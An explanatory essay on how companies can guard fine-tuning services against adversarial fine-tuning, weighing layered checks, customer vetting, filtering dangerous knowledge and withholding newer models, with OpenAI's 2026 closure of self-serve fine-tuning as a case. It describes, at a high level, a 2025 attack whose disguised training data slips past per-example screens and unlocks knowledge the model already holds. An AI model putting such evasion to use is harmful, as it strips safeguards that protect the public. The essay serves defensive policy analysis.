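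A company can keep fine-tuning open to anyone who pays and rely on several different checks. OpenAI did this in 2024, when it promised "layered safety mitigations" for fine-tuned GPT-4o, including continuous automated tests and monitoring of use. Egler and colleagues propose an auditing agent as an additional check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, and they have released its code.

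Combining several checks is attractive because honest customers keep the service and an attacker has to get past every check. Suppose three checks each catch half of all attacks and wrongly flag 1% of honest jobs, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, of attacks and wrongly flag 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of honest jobs.

This calculation does not hold for the 2025 attack. If two of the three checks are pointwise, they catch almost none of the jobs that use the attack, so detection falls back to about 50%, while honest customers still face false alarms from all three. Detection therefore depends on how many of the checks use information from more than one example. In August 2025, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* described companies' safeguards as focused on screening the uploaded data.

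False alarms also add up. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API. Even at 100,000 jobs, a false-alarm rate of three per cent would flag 3,000 harmless ones, and the company would have to review them or turn the customers away.

### Approved customers and narrow uses

Companies can also sell fine-tuning only to customers they have approved. Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available in May 2026, but only to approved customers. Halawi and colleagues recommended limits of this kind in 2024 for closed models far ahead of open ones. OpenAI has also run a smaller programme in which its researchers trained models together with selected customers.

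A company with few customers can have employees examine every fine-tuning job. Employees can also compare the data with the purpose the company approved. Protein descriptions that would be unremarkable in an open service look odd from a firm that asked to fine-tune a model for contract law.

Vetting customers puts small companies and newcomers at a disadvantage, because they may find it hard to prove that they are trustworthy. A company that sells fine-tuning also has to keep checking customers after it approves them.

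In May 2026 OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Microsoft closed fine-tuning of GPT-4o to new customers after 31 March. These rules keep out an attacker who opens a new account, but they are not vetting, because they depend on a customer's history with the service and not on what the customer wants to do.

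It is also unclear how far the 2025 result applies to the GPT-5 service. Davies and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the answers. They did not test reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces its own answers.

### Models without the dangerous knowledge

A company could also offer fine-tuning only of models that lack the dangerous knowledge, for instance because the company filtered it out of the original training data. Disguising a dataset would then help an attacker much less, because the fine-tuning in the 2025 test worked by releasing answers the model already knew. An attacker could try to teach the model the missing facts, but would need to have them first, and an ordinary screen can catch a dataset that spells them out.

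Filtering out dangerous knowledge would make a model less useful to honest customers in medicine and biology, where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. It also works better for some dangers than others. A company might be able to remove a narrow body of facts about a weapon, but finding software flaws to repair them takes much the same skill as finding them to break in. The 2025 study's copyright questions pose a similar problem, since answering them relies largely on ordinary knowledge of software and the internet.

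A company that takes this course needs evidence that the model is harmless even after determined retraining. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes a way to get it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High" capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

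The same test would also be useful for a closed model before a company opens it to fine-tuning. It measures how bad the outcome would be if every check failed, so the company doesn't have to guess which attack will come. But the result applies only to the model tested, and comparisons with other models quickly become outdated. OpenAI, for example, will retire o3 on 11 December 2026.

### Keeping the strongest models out

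A company can let customers fine-tune its older models but only prompt its newest ones, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists three GPT-4.1 models, all from April 2025, although customers can already prompt GPT-6 models. OpenAI doesn't give a safety reason for this choice in the guide.

Offering fine-tuning only on older models is safer because a successful attacker gets at most those models' abilities, which are more likely to be available elsewhere. But honest customers then have to choose between the best model and one adapted to their work.

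How much a customer loses without fine-tuning depends on how well prompts can replace it. OpenAI says fine-tuning lets customers use shorter prompts and cheaper models, train on more examples than would fit in a single request, and avoid putting sensitive data in every prompt. More capable models reduce the need for some of this, but they don't replace fine-tuning for customers who need a cheap model.

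### OpenAI closes its service

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning, the service that Davies and colleagues had attacked. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

In October OpenAI set the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both at 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models at the last moment will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown. OpenAI gave customers three months' notice, although its usual minimum for generally available models is six.

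The public notice gives no reason for closing the service, but OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better, that prompt-based approaches are "now cheaper and faster", and that it was therefore "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same explanation. The explanation concerns demand and cost, not misuse, and there is no evidence that the 2025 study influenced the decision.

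Customers suggested other reasons. One wrote in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company might want to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, thought it was short of computing power. Either could be true alongside the stated reason.

A customer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieved documents could not keep a personality consistent. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, gave Sawers an account that suggests the loss is uneven. Voss said that a few companies with their own machine learning teams train models more than ever, while most developers have moved to improving the prompts and tools around a model.

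### What other companies offer

OpenAI's closure is not part of a wider withdrawal from fine-tuning. Microsoft still lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for fine-tuning and plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI stops its own. In April 2026 it extended training of o4-mini to more than 13 regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving*, published in October, introduced a cheaper way to run several fine-tuned models on the same hardware. The company also takes a layered approach to safety, with additional checks on both training data and finished models.

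According to Sawers, businesses in May 2026 could also fine-tune Google's Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Davies and colleagues tested neither service, but their argument would apply to either one to the extent that the service relies on pointwise checks.

Microsoft's service also fine-tunes open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and models from Mistral. Screening the training data for these models is no easier, because an attacker can disguise it in the same way. But refusing to train the model achieves less, since the customer can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. A refusal may still stop an unskilled attacker, who would lose the service's hardware and convenience.

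### What an assessor can ask for

Davies and colleagues cite *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for their definition of misuse. NIST, the US standards institute, published this draft guidance in January 2025, a month before the study appeared, so it could not take the study's findings into account.

The government study's call for tests of other defences gives an assessor a useful standard. A company's screen may reject 99% of openly harmful datasets, but that figure is almost no evidence of how well it stops an attack in which no example is harmful. The assessor would need a separate result for such attacks, measured at a false positive rate the company could tolerate with its real customers. If the company has no such result, it is safer to assume that the attack gets through, and a worst-case test like OpenAI's becomes the main evidence.

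### Where the courses part

The choice between these courses can be written as a rough comparison. If a company keeps its service open, the extra harm it should expect is

a × (1 − d) × (H − H₀)

where a is the number of attackers, d is the share whom the company stops in time, H is the harm that each could do with the fine-tuned closed model, and H₀ is the harm that each could do with the best model available elsewhere. The company has to weigh this against what honest customers would lose if it restricted the service.

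The 2025 study is about the chance of detecting an attack, which is close to zero when a company relies on pointwise checks and the attacker uses the study's method. Better auditing raises that chance. Vetting customers makes attacks less likely, and filtering the training data or withholding the strongest models limits the harm an attack can do. A company that doubts its checks can therefore still reduce the risk, but these measures burden honest customers in different ways.

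Companies disagree about how much customers will lose. OpenAI implied in its email that most will lose little. Microsoft's customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned GPT-4o models, and Microsoft gave them more time.

The kind of knowledge matters as much as the number of attackers. If the worst outcome is more pirated films, a company can reasonably accept a d of one half and act on the cases it finds later. If one success could help someone kill many people, an average detection rate is the wrong measure, and the case for lowering H is much stronger.

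Open-weight models set the value of H₀. Where they already supply the same knowledge as the closed model, H − H₀ is near zero and closing the service protects hardly anyone, though a company may still not want to be the supplier. Closing it may even send both honest and dishonest customers to open-weight models, which they can train without monitoring. Where a closed model is well ahead, the difference is large and restrictions do the most good. This favours strict limits on the newest models and easier access to older ones. Microsoft's service roughly follows this pattern. Customers need approval to fine-tune GPT-5, while Microsoft recommends GPT-4.1 to those just getting started.
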